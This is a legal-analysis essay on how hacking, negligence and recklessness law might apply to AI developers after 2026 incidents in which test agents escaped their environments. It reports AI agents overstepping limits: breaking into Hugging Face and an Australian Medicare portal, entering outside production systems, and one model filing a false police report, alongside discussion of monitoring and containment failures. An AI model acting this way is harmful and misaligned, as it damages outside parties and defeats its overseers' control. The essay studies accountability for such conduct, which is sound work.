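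Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its models were capable of it. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, a repeat is at least "knowing". Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed intrusions since July, so by his reasoning no AI company can still claim ignorance.

Kajunju's argument is strong, but it merges knowing that harm will eventually happen with knowing that a particular act will cause it. A construction firm that builds forty towers can be almost certain that a worker will die on one of them, but we don't say that it knowingly kills him. We ask whether it took proper precautions, and we may call it reckless if it ignored an obvious danger. Similarly, a developer that runs thousands of tests may know that some agent will eventually escape without knowing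 that an agent in today's test will break into Hugging Face. This distinction weakens as warnings become more specific. If agents escaped from a particular environment yesterday and entered a particular company's servers, a developer that restarts the same test unchanged can hardly claim it didn't know what would happen.

### Legal Advocates v. OpenAI

In California, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has tried to get around these difficulties with state law. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under section 502 of the state's Penal Code, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone or something else to access it. Because of the words "or causes", the plaintiff doesn't have to show that a person at OpenAI did the hacking, though it still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

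The complaint tries to establish knowledge in two ways. It alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The allegation about the agents requires a court to treat software as capable of knowledge and to attribute that knowledge to the company. The allegation about the staff is more conventional, but it needs evidence that somebody knew more than OpenAI has admitted.

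Legal Advocates also invokes section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't answer a civil claim by saying that its agents acted on their own.

The section applies to civil actions, not to criminal prosecutions. A defendant may still raise other defences and offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and whether other people were at fault. The section doesn't create a new right to sue or lower the mental state that another law requires.

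Defendants can no longer argue that the AI did it by itself. But if they say that none of them knew, they are denying something the plaintiff has to prove. The evidence for the two claims is nearly identical, which makes them hard for the court to separate. If the court treats the denial as the forbidden defence in other words, "knowingly" will mean very little whenever an AI system is involved. If it accepts the denial, section 1714.46 will do little for plaintiffs under the hacking law, though it will still matter in negligence cases, where they needn't prove knowledge.

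Another problem is that Legal Advocates says it was not hacked, as far as it knows. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue, which here means Hugging Face. Legal Advocates' founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" should act after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't sue and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

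So the group sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue over a breach of another statute if the plaintiff has itself lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted staff time as a sufficient loss for a doctors' association fighting an insurer's policy, provided the staff were responding to a threat to the association's existing mission and not preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could answer that explaining AI incidents to regulators is Legal Advocates' ordinary work.

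The plaintiff is seeking court orders, not damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. If OpenAI is telling the truth about what happened in July, the intrusion would have happened even if it had obeyed that order. An order against unfair business practices could do more, because Legal Advocates wants it to change how OpenAI develops and tests models.

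OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the case has not gone beyond allegations. California's own suit, filed seven weeks later, depends less on what anyone knew, because it pleads unfair competition and public nuisance. A court can find a testing programme unfair or a nuisance without finding that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter a stranger's computer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference between those two words could decide a hacking case, because a company that ignored the signs knew about them, while one that missed them was at most careless.

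### Britain and Australia

British law has much the same structure. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if he makes a computer do something in order to get access that he knows is unauthorised. He needn't have a particular target, so someone who releases a program to get into whatever it can find is guilty. Under section 3, which covers impairing a computer, he need only be reckless about the impairment, but he must know that his act is unauthorised. In 2015 Parliament added an offence for serious damage to things like human welfare or the economy, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment in the worst cases. Here too, he must know that his act is unauthorised but need only be reckless about the damage.

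British courts have been less willing than American ones to treat an employee's state of mind as the company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket's branch manager was too junior to count. In 2023, Parliament widened the group to include senior managers for fraud and other economic crimes. If an on-call engineer sees an alert and lets a test continue, the company might therefore have a guilty mind under American law but not under British law.

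OpenAI models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to California's complaint as summarised in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bot Mutiny reports that one of the sites was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A person "causes" the access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so an engineer in San Francisco who started the test may well have caused the access in Canberra. The law can also apply to conduct abroad that has its result in Australia. But the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is an obstacle in the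 Medicare case just as it is in the Hugging Face case.

Australian law offers a way to prove a company's intention or knowledge that American federal law lacks. A court can attribute either to a company whose corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" breaking the law in question. California blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. That allegation is mainly background in the American suit, but it could help prove guilt in an Australian prosecution. Prosecutors would have to show that the culture tolerated unauthorised access, not just that the company was in a hurry. They have rarely used the provision.

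### Permission and scope

Security testers routinely do what these statutes otherwise forbid, and their work is lawful because they have the owner's consent, recorded in their rules of engagement. But that consent has to come from someone entitled to give it. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired two testers to try to break into a county courthouse, and the sheriff arrested them inside. They had a signed authorisation, but he argued that the state couldn't consent to a break-in at a county-owned building. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The same problem can easily arise on computer networks, because a company's data is often on machines that it rents.

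Breaking an agreement about how to use a computer is not always a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his corrupt purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. A tester who misuses a machine on his authorised list may therefore face a contract claim, but he risks prosecution if he enters a machine that isn't on it.

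Suppose a bank hires a tester to attack twenty of its servers, and he gives the job to an AI agent. During the night the agent moves on to a computer belonging to the bank's payroll contractor. The contractor never consented, so this access is unauthorised. If the tester is watching and lets the agent carry on because the results are interesting, he now intends the access, and a prosecutor has an ordinary hacking case. If he is asleep, he has probably committed no hacking offence, although the contractor could sue him for carelessness. If he switched off the log because he strongly suspected what it would show, his conduct may amount to wilful blindness.

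Developers need no outside permission to test agents on their own machines, as long as the agents stay there. But in July Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations during hacking tests. According to Mondaq, a "misconfiguration" had left some test environments connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic found them only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records. Google has also reported unauthorised access during a security evaluation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

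Ohm's substitution of an employee for the agent works less well in Anthropic's case. An employee whose boss told him the network was sealed could honestly believe that every machine on it was part of the exercise, and so lack the knowledge the offence requires. The OpenAI agents that described their conduct as out of scope are much closer to a guilty employee. Yet the two companies' criminal exposure is about the same, because in both cases it depends on the staff rather than the agents.

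A human tester stays within the scope agreed in writing partly because he could go to prison for leaving it. An AI agent faces no such penalty, so the developer has to enforce the scope through the test environment and through people who watch the run and can stop it.

The law firm writing on Mondaq advises companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it. It thinks such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. This is sensible advice for a company that assessed the risk properly, but if a company recorded a serious danger and went ahead anyway, a prosecutor could use the same record to show who knew about the danger.

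### Changing the Act

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". An executive order can give prosecutors priority for resources, but it can't change a statute that requires the defendant to have acted "intentionally". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, concludes that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

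The obvious amendment would make it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorised access. But Bailey doubts that a change would help, because laws like this one are supposed to be neutral between technologies. A neutral version would also apply to a student whose badly written program gets into a university's records, or to a firm whose backup software connects to the wrong company's computers. A version limited to AI agents would exclude them, but Congress would have to define an AI agent, and ordinary software increasingly contains one.

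A hacking law would also not cover everything that agents do. Four non-profits sued five AI developers on 12 November to freeze the most advanced work. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an Anthropic model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A person who knowingly files a false police report commits an offence, but not a hacking offence, and here too, perhaps nobody acted knowingly.

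Victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for damage or loss, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must prove that the defendant committed one of the Act's offences, including the mental state it requires. Congress expressly ruled out claims under the Act for the negligent design of software, so a victim who can show only that a developer was careless has to sue under the general law of negligence.

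## What is reasonable care when the industry has no settled practice?

A victim who sues a developer for carelessness has to prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused his loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. He doesn't have to prove what anyone at the developer knew or intended.

Two years before the Hugging Face intrusion, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) described a similar hypothetical case. A company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, to see whether the model can do it. The worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages property around the world.

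Duty is easy to establish because everyone owes reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably put at risk. The owner of a ruined computer can therefore sue even if he has never used the company's products.

He also has a loss that courts recognize, because the worm damaged his property. But courts tend to reject claims for "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without any injury to a person or property. A shop that loses a day's sales because the worm disabled its payment company may get nothing. Some courts make exceptions, notably for data breaches.

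Causation requires that the loss would not have happened without the carelessness. If the worm would have escaped from a well-built environment too, the poor one didn't cause the damage. The kind of harm must also be foreseeable, though its details need not be. A developer might argue that the model was the real cause. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, finds that argument weak, because a company that sends out a volatile system without proper controls is probably still responsible for what the system does.

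That leaves breach, which means falling short of reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the company in their example could plausibly be liable, but they found little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough came out of a harbour accident. On 4 January 1944, a tug's crew in New York adjusted the lines of some moored barges, and six broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and hadn't come back. It sank with its cargo of flour.

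In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the court had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand looked through a century of similar cases and found no general rule. He said the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent for not taking those precautions if B is less than P multiplied by L.

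Hand mentioned the short January days and the busy wartime harbour, but did no arithmetic. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

In *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, Feldman and Kim argue that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the one economists now use under his name. The modern version compares the cost of a precaution with the *reduction* in expected harm it brings, since few precautions remove a danger altogether.

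Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a system that monitors agents during hacking tests. Without it, there is a 5 per cent chance that agents will escape and do $100 million of damage, which makes the expected harm $5 million. With it, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the expected harm to $1 million. The system prevents $4 million of expected harm for $2 million, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

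Now suppose that the system cuts the chance only from 5 per cent to 4. It prevents $1 million of expected harm and still costs $2 million, so the developer may leave it out. (Hand's own wording, read literally, would condemn the developer here too, because the total expected harm of $5 million is more than $2 million.)

The legal answer changes when a monitoring system lowers the risk by two percentage points, and nobody can say whether a real system lowers it by more or less than that. Telling a 5 per cent risk from a 4 per cent risk by counting accidents would take several thousand tests with the system and several thousand without it. The models would have to stay much the same throughout, but developers keep replacing them.

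The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If an escape could cost $1 billion, reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $10 million, so the developer needs the system after all. An engineer who expects an escaped agent to copy a few files and a critic who expects it to black out a city can both apply the formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

The formula works better for cheap precautions. Suppose having a second engineer review every alarm would cost $20,000. If an escape could cause a loss of $100 million, the review is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an escape by at least 0.02 percentage points. A jury can accept that without knowing whether the original risk was 5 per cent or 1 per cent. A plaintiff's best approach is therefore to look for a cheap precaution that the developer failed to take.

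### The tugs without radios

Fifteen years earlier, Hand had decided a case about a cheap precaution, a working radio. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter, at least three of them after receiving radio reports. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had brought their own radios, one home-made, but neither worked properly.

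No law required a tug to carry a radio receiver. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), still found the tugs' owner at fault because he thought carrying one was almost a universal practice. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastal tugs carried radios.

On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) disagreed with the lower court about the industry's practice. He wrote that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and the other owners left that to their crews. He still held the owner liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and courts ultimately decide what care is required.

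Lawyers quote that line against any industry that cites its own customs as a defense. Hand didn't strictly need it, because he had found that the tug business had no settled custom. His narrower reasoning fits AI better. He wrote that if some firms have thought a device necessary and others have done without it, a court can say that the careful ones were right and the others "too slack".

OpenAI has replied to California that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has faced. If OpenAI means that its rivals were equally lax, the argument fails for the same reason as the tug owner's. The argument would be much stronger if OpenAI could show that its rivals took every sensible precaution and their agents still escaped, because that would suggest that reasonable care does not prevent such escapes.

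The comparison with radios has limits. A radio was cheap, fairly reliable and already familiar in 1928, whereas nobody sells a proven device for containing frontier agents. Choi thinks the law would expect an AI developer to know the commonly used techniques but would not require it to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. The common techniques may also be hard to identify. Two judges read the same testimony about tugs and disagreed about what tug owners usually did, and AI companies do much of their testing in private.

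### How much a written standard helps

Many companies want AI standards partly because they hope following one will protect them in court. Hurwitz and Lu looked at how well that has worked in other industries. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near the word "liability", then picked out by hand the decisions that discussed in substance how much a standard mattered. This left 107 cases, including disputes over ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

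They concluded that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive", and that a defendant rarely loses merely because it failed to comply. Courts mostly treat a standard as one piece of evidence, and what it can prove depends on its date. A Mississippi court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. A federal appeal court, however, let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been possible. So if developers agree in 2027 on rules for containing agents, a plaintiff could use them to show that better containment was feasible in July 2026, but would struggle to prove from them what OpenAI should have known at the time.

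The exceptions come from legislatures. A Michigan statute protected makers of federally approved drugs from liability in most cases. In Texas, a carmaker that meets federal safety standards is presumed not liable, but a plaintiff can overcome that presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate.

Hurwitz and Lu admit that their sample is not comprehensive and is too small for statistical analysis. It also mixes states with different rules and covers only reported decisions, so it misses cases that settled without one. They base "almost never" on their reading of the cases, not on a calculated percentage.

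They also disclose that they gave ChatGPT their case summaries and outlines, asked it to look for patterns, and had it draft the two parts of the article that present the survey and apply it to AI. They revised the draft and tested the chatbot for invented citations, but mistakes remain. One footnote attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to *The T.J. Hooper*, but the phrase is not in Hand's opinion. Another cites *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, apparently a blend of two cases that the article cites separately. Individual cases from the survey are therefore worth checking before relying on them. The general finding is safer because it agrees with Hand's reasoning and with long-established American law.

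### Breaking a safety law

A statute can help a plaintiff more than a private standard can. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant who breaks a safety law has breached his duty of care if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. In 1920 New York's highest court applied the doctrine to a man who had driven a buggy at night without the lights required by law, so it did not have to decide whether a careful driver would have used them.

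The doctrine is currently of little help against AI developers, because almost no law specifies how they must contain a test. The hacking statutes don't help, because mere carelessness doesn't violate them. The new state laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks may not help either. In 1926 the same New York court heard a case about an unlicensed practitioner who had injured a patient. He had broken the law by practising without a licence, but the court held that this did not prove he had treated her carelessly. Similarly, a developer that fails to publish a required document hasn't necessarily failed to contain its tests properly.

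Obeying a statute also doesn't prove that a defendant was careful. Hurwitz and Lu describe statutory standards as a minimum, so reasonable care may require more. If a law required two barriers around a hacking test and a careful developer would have added a third, a developer who used only two could still be negligent.

### Judging the people who build AI

Choi argues that AI regulation should focus on what the people who designed, tested and maintained a system did, as a negligence court would. Most proposals, in Choi's view, focus on the model instead. Regulators measure how much computing power went into it, and product law examines its features. Both approaches let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm. In a negligence case, their employer would normally pay the damages, because companies are liable for their staff's carelessness at work.

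But he also sees a difficulty with asking what a reasonable engineer would do. Reasonable care works well as a measure when people broadly agree about good practice, but software developers have argued about theirs for decades without settling it. Courts have faced this problem with doctors and lawyers, whom they judge by "customary care". A doctor who follows an established practice of the profession is not negligent, even if most other doctors prefer a different one. Choi thinks this is arguably a better fit for AI, because methods are still changing quickly and a single standard might rule out good ones too early.

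Suppose half of all developers let agents run overnight with only automated monitoring, while the other half keep a person on duty. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury could decide that automated monitoring alone was careless. Under customary care, neither group would be liable as long as experts recognised both practices as established. A developer that didn't monitor its agents at all would still be liable, because Choi's version allows courts to condemn obviously unacceptable practices. Choi's version would also force experts to describe industry practice in open court.

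Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will accept this. Doctors need a licence, and a medical board can discipline them, whereas nobody licenses AI engineers. Choi accepts that many commentators consider licensing essential to a profession but doesn't necessarily agree.

A more serious objection starts from Van der Merwe and colleagues' warning that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful. In an industry of a few firms racing one another, a test of customary care could make the resulting carelessness the legal standard. Hand refused to let tug owners set their own test, even though there were far more of them than there are frontier developers.

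### The evidence available today

A court deciding a case now could draw on several sources, none of them decisive. One is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and sets out broad goals such as safety, resilience and privacy. Choi notes that it leaves thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". A plaintiff could use it to argue that a developer never assessed a risk, but it won't help either side show whether a 5 per cent risk of escape was too high.

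Expert witnesses would probably make most of the argument, since few jurors can judge a test environment themselves. The judge first decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. In the cases that Hurwitz and Lu collected, judges excluded some experts who mentioned a standard without applying it to the facts. One judge was more tolerant of an expert who borrowed an "equivalent" standard because none existed for the machine in question. An AI expert might similarly borrow a standard from computer security, but would have to explain why rules for keeping out intruders are also suitable for containing agents that try to escape.

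A developer's own safety framework is also evidence, and plaintiffs can use it against the developer. Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2006 Massachusetts case in which a lorry reversed without a working alarm and killed a police officer. The haulage company's safety policy required the alarm, and the state's highest court accepted the breach of that policy as evidence of negligence. If a developer has promised to pause testing after a certain kind of warning but continues after such a warning, a plaintiff can argue that the company itself thought a pause was possible and necessary.

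A promise in a company's published framework does not usually create a legal duty on its own. Courts often look for evidence that somebody relied on the promise or that the company's conduct increased the danger. Still, a demanding framework gives the company's opponents more to quote than a vague one, so companies have a reason to promise little.

American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use improvements a company made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might then be afraid to make them. But if the company claims that a safer method was impossible, the plaintiff can point out that it now uses one.

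### The case for and against OpenAI

If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for negligence over the July intrusion, the parties would have argued about breach, meaning whether OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care. They would hardly have disputed that OpenAI owed a duty of care, because a company that sets agents to break into computers puts at risk any computer the agents can reach.

Hugging Face's lawyers would do better to concentrate on what OpenAI did when things went wrong than on the design of the test environment, because challenging the design would require them to show what a good one looks like. OpenAI had three warnings between late May and 5 July, and it resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

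If, for example, keeping the tests offline for another week would have cost OpenAI $3 million and an escape would have cost outsiders $20 million, the extra week would have been worth it as long as it lowered the chance of an escape by at least 15 percentage points. That estimate would be implausibly high for a test with no history of problems, but a jury might well accept it for one that had produced three warnings in about six weeks.

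Hugging Face has an even better argument about monitoring. The agents had been on the internet for about three days before the break-in began. An alert within the first two days would have given OpenAI time to stop them, but the alert came eight days after the break-in began.

OpenAI would answer that it took precautions by running the tests in an isolated environment and making fixes before it resumed. No standard required it to do more, and its rivals' containment failed too. It would add that a pause does more than leave computers idle, because it delays the hacking tests a developer uses to learn that a model is dangerous before releasing it. It would also remind the jury to judge the decision by what a careful developer could have known on 7 July. After hearing about 700 agents attacking a company, jurors will find it hard to believe that the attack ever looked unlikely.

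The fact that OpenAI's leaders misjudged the messages between agents would not in itself be a defence, just as Menlove's sincere belief that his haystack was safe did not help him. Their misjudgment would help only if experts testified that other careful developers would have made it too, which is difficult to argue when one of OpenAI's own teams had noticed the messages in May.

On causation, OpenAI could argue that another week offline might not have revealed the weakness the agents used. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the alert was late.

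Based on the facts OpenAI has published, Hugging Face would have a good case on the monitoring, a fair one on the restart and a weak one on the design of the environment. The monitoring claim is the strongest because a jury could decide it without a precise estimate of the risk. Unpublished evidence could strengthen or weaken any of these claims.

Even then, Hugging Face would have to show a loss that the law compensates. The agents copied code and data but seem to have destroyed little, and much of the cost was probably staff time spent investigating and cleaning up. OpenAI would call this pure economic loss, while Hugging Face would compare it to a data breach. A court might never have ruled on these questions, because the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

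## When does risky AI development become reckless?

A negligent developer has to pay for the damage it causes, and a reckless one may also owe punitive damages or face prosecution. A bill that OpenAI supported in Illinois in 2026 would have denied its protection to reckless developers. Whether a developer is reckless or only negligent depends largely on whether people at the company noticed the risk.

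California's suit comes close to alleging recklessness. The Los Angeles Times quotes the attorney general's office as saying that OpenAI chose to test "models it knew to be dangerous" in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment". In the quoted words, the office alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, but not that it knew the environment was flawed. Knowledge of the flaws would be much stronger evidence of recklessness.

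### The Model Penal Code

Each American state writes its own criminal law, but many took their definition of recklessness from the *Model Penal Code*, completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. The *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, for example, use the same wording. Under this definition, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. A "person" can also be a company.

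Conscious disregard means the defendant noticed the risk and went ahead anyway. The risk must be the one the crime concerns. In a manslaughter case, that is the risk of someone dying, so it isn't enough that an engineer knew an agent might copy another company's files.

OpenAI holds most of the evidence about who noticed what. California alleges in its complaint that the company answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says its leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. If that is true, those leaders did not consciously disregard the danger that the messages revealed. But the staff who advised against stopping the test on 27 June had at least considered stopping it, and a prosecutor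 would want to know how serious they thought the risk was.

Whether a risk is justified depends on why the defendant takes it. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills half of all patients if this patient will certainly die without it. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that this part of the test is objective, so the defendant's own opinion doesn't settle the matter. A developer can say that hacking tests reveal dangerous abilities before criminals get hold of them. That is a good reason to run the tests, but not to run them unmonitored if having someone on duty would cost little and not affect the results.

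### How large is a substantial risk?

In April 1997 Nathan Hall, a lift operator at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, skied down the mountain after work, lost control and hit another skier, who died. Two courts threw out the manslaughter charge because his skiing was less likely than not to cause a death. In 2000 the state's supreme court reinstated the charge, holding that a risk well below 50 per cent can be substantial, depending on both the likelihood and the gravity of the harm. A jury later convicted Hall of a lesser offence, criminally negligent homicide.

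On that reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe would surely be substantial, and a much smaller one might be too. But experts disagree about whether the chance is anywhere near 1 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) put it at 0.38 per cent. Individual researchers have given figures from below 0.01 per cent to above 90 per cent.

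A prosecutor who relied on the risk of extinction would face respected scientists testifying that it is negligible, and reasonable doubt is enough to acquit. The prosecutor would have a stronger case with a smaller, more familiar risk, such as agents escaping a test environment they have already escaped once.

### A gross deviation from what?

A Colorado statute required skiers to control their speed and look out for people below them. In Hall's case, the state supreme court said that an extreme breach of that duty could be evidence of a gross deviation. No statute imposes a comparable duty for hacking tests. To convict a developer, a jury would have to decide how far the developer had fallen below a level of care that nobody has set.

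OpenAI's reply that every major laboratory has faced the same problem is therefore a stronger defense against a charge of recklessness than against a claim of negligence. A court can find a whole industry careless, as Judge Hand was willing to do with the tug owners, but a prosecutor would find it harder to persuade twelve jurors beyond reasonable doubt that a company behaved outrageously when its competitors were doing much the same.

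The lack of an industry standard isn't a complete defence, though, because the Code compares the defendant with a law-abiding person, who needn't be an AI developer. A jury doesn't need a standard to condemn a company that restarts a hacking test unchanged after three escapes. Cases like OpenAI's are harder, because the company did make changes and the jury has to decide whether they were inadequate enough to be criminal.

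Charging the company with criminal negligence would not avoid this difficulty. Under the Code, a defendant can be negligent without noticing the risk, but only if failing to notice it was a gross deviation from reasonable care.

### The company that tests and the company that doesn't

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have trained equally capable models. Each model has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into an outside network and doing serious damage during a month of internal use. Alder spends $5 million on tests, and its engineers report the 2 per cent risk. The chief executive reads the report, approves changes that halve the risk and continues using the model. Birch skips the tests, saving $5 million, and continues using its model with the risk still at 2 per cent. Both models then break into hospital networks, and a patient dies at each hospital.

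A prosecutor investigating Alder will find a report that states the risk and shows that the chief executive read it. Birch is harder to call reckless, even though it took twice the risk, because a prosecutor will find no such record there.

Alder's tests count somewhat in its favor, because halving the risk is evidence that it took the danger seriously and may make the remaining risk easier to justify. Birch would probably do worse in a negligence case, since a jury could easily conclude that a careful company would have tested. But a lawyer concerned only with avoiding a criminal charge might advise a developer to test less, or at least to keep fewer records.

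Under the Model Penal Code, if a person is too drunk to notice a risk that he would have noticed sober, a court treats him as if he had noticed it. The Code has no similar rule for a company that is unaware of a risk because it didn't test for it.

### Wilful blindness

The doctrine of wilful blindness covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. In the leading American case, a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for American patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold the fryers to American retailers. Under patent law, SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was leading those retailers to infringe a patent.

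In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), eight of the nine justices held that wilful blindness could substitute for that knowledge. The evidence was enough to show both conditions for wilful blindness, that Pentalpha believed SEB's fryer was very probably patented and that it deliberately avoided finding out. The justices could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later.

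Birch would meet the two conditions if its safety team had warned that the model could probably break into outside networks and the chief executive had cancelled the tests to avoid having results. It would not meet them if he had cancelled the tests only because he thought $5 million was too much to spend, because indifference to a known risk is not enough.

The prosecutor would also have to choose the fact carefully. People at Birch could believe it highly probable that the model was able to attack a hospital, but not that it would do so that month, since the chance of that was 2 per cent.

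Prosecutors don't need the doctrine of wilful blindness for many charges of recklessness. The doctrine substitutes for proof of knowledge, but recklessness requires only awareness of a risk, and an executive who cancels a test because he is afraid of the result is already aware of one. Birch's best defence is that nobody there considered the risk. Since July 2026, a frontier developer could hardly make that claim credibly, but without test results it could still say that it thought the risk was tiny.

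Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter, objected that "Willful blindness is not knowledge" and that a person's blame may depend on why he stayed ignorant. He doubted that a defence lawyer who avoids finding out whether his client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly presents the lie. The majority's two conditions make no exception for good reasons to stay ignorant, and AI developers can have such reasons. One company may not read its customers' conversations because it wants to protect their privacy. Another may refuse to run hacking tests because such a test led to the attack on Hugging Face.

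Kennedy also complained that the court, without having heard from criminal defence lawyers, seemed to be endorsing the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* likewise noted that the ruling could reach that far. The Model Penal Code's version is more lenient toward optimistic defendants. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

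### Executives' public warnings

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that within a year an incident like the July attack could lead to AI "taking over the entire internet", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California congressman, took such statements as several companies admitting that "what they are creating is not safe". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Senator Josh Hawley objecting to "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us".

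American courts generally allow a company's opponents to use its executives' statements against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developers' own warnings about misuse help show that misuse is foreseeable, which matters in a negligence case. The warnings could matter more in a recklessness case, because an executive who has described a danger in public can't easily claim he was unaware of it.

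A general warning doesn't prove awareness of a particular danger. A builder can know that scaffolding sometimes collapses without knowing that a bolt is loose on his own site. Amodei was writing about where the whole industry might be in a year. Someone who warns of a danger and takes precautions against it also isn't disregarding it. A public warning would be much stronger evidence of recklessness if, a week later, the same executive told his staff to skip a safety test to meet a launch date.

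If prosecutors make too much of executives' public warnings about catastrophe, executives will stop giving them, just as companies may stop testing if the results are used against them. For a similar reason, the law of evidence prevents some repairs made after an accident from being used to prove fault, but it doesn't similarly protect warnings given beforehand. A speech about catastrophe is weak evidence by itself. It is mainly useful alongside a specific internal warning, because an executive who gave the speech can't easily claim that he read the warning but didn't understand why it mattered.

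### Gross negligence and punitive damages

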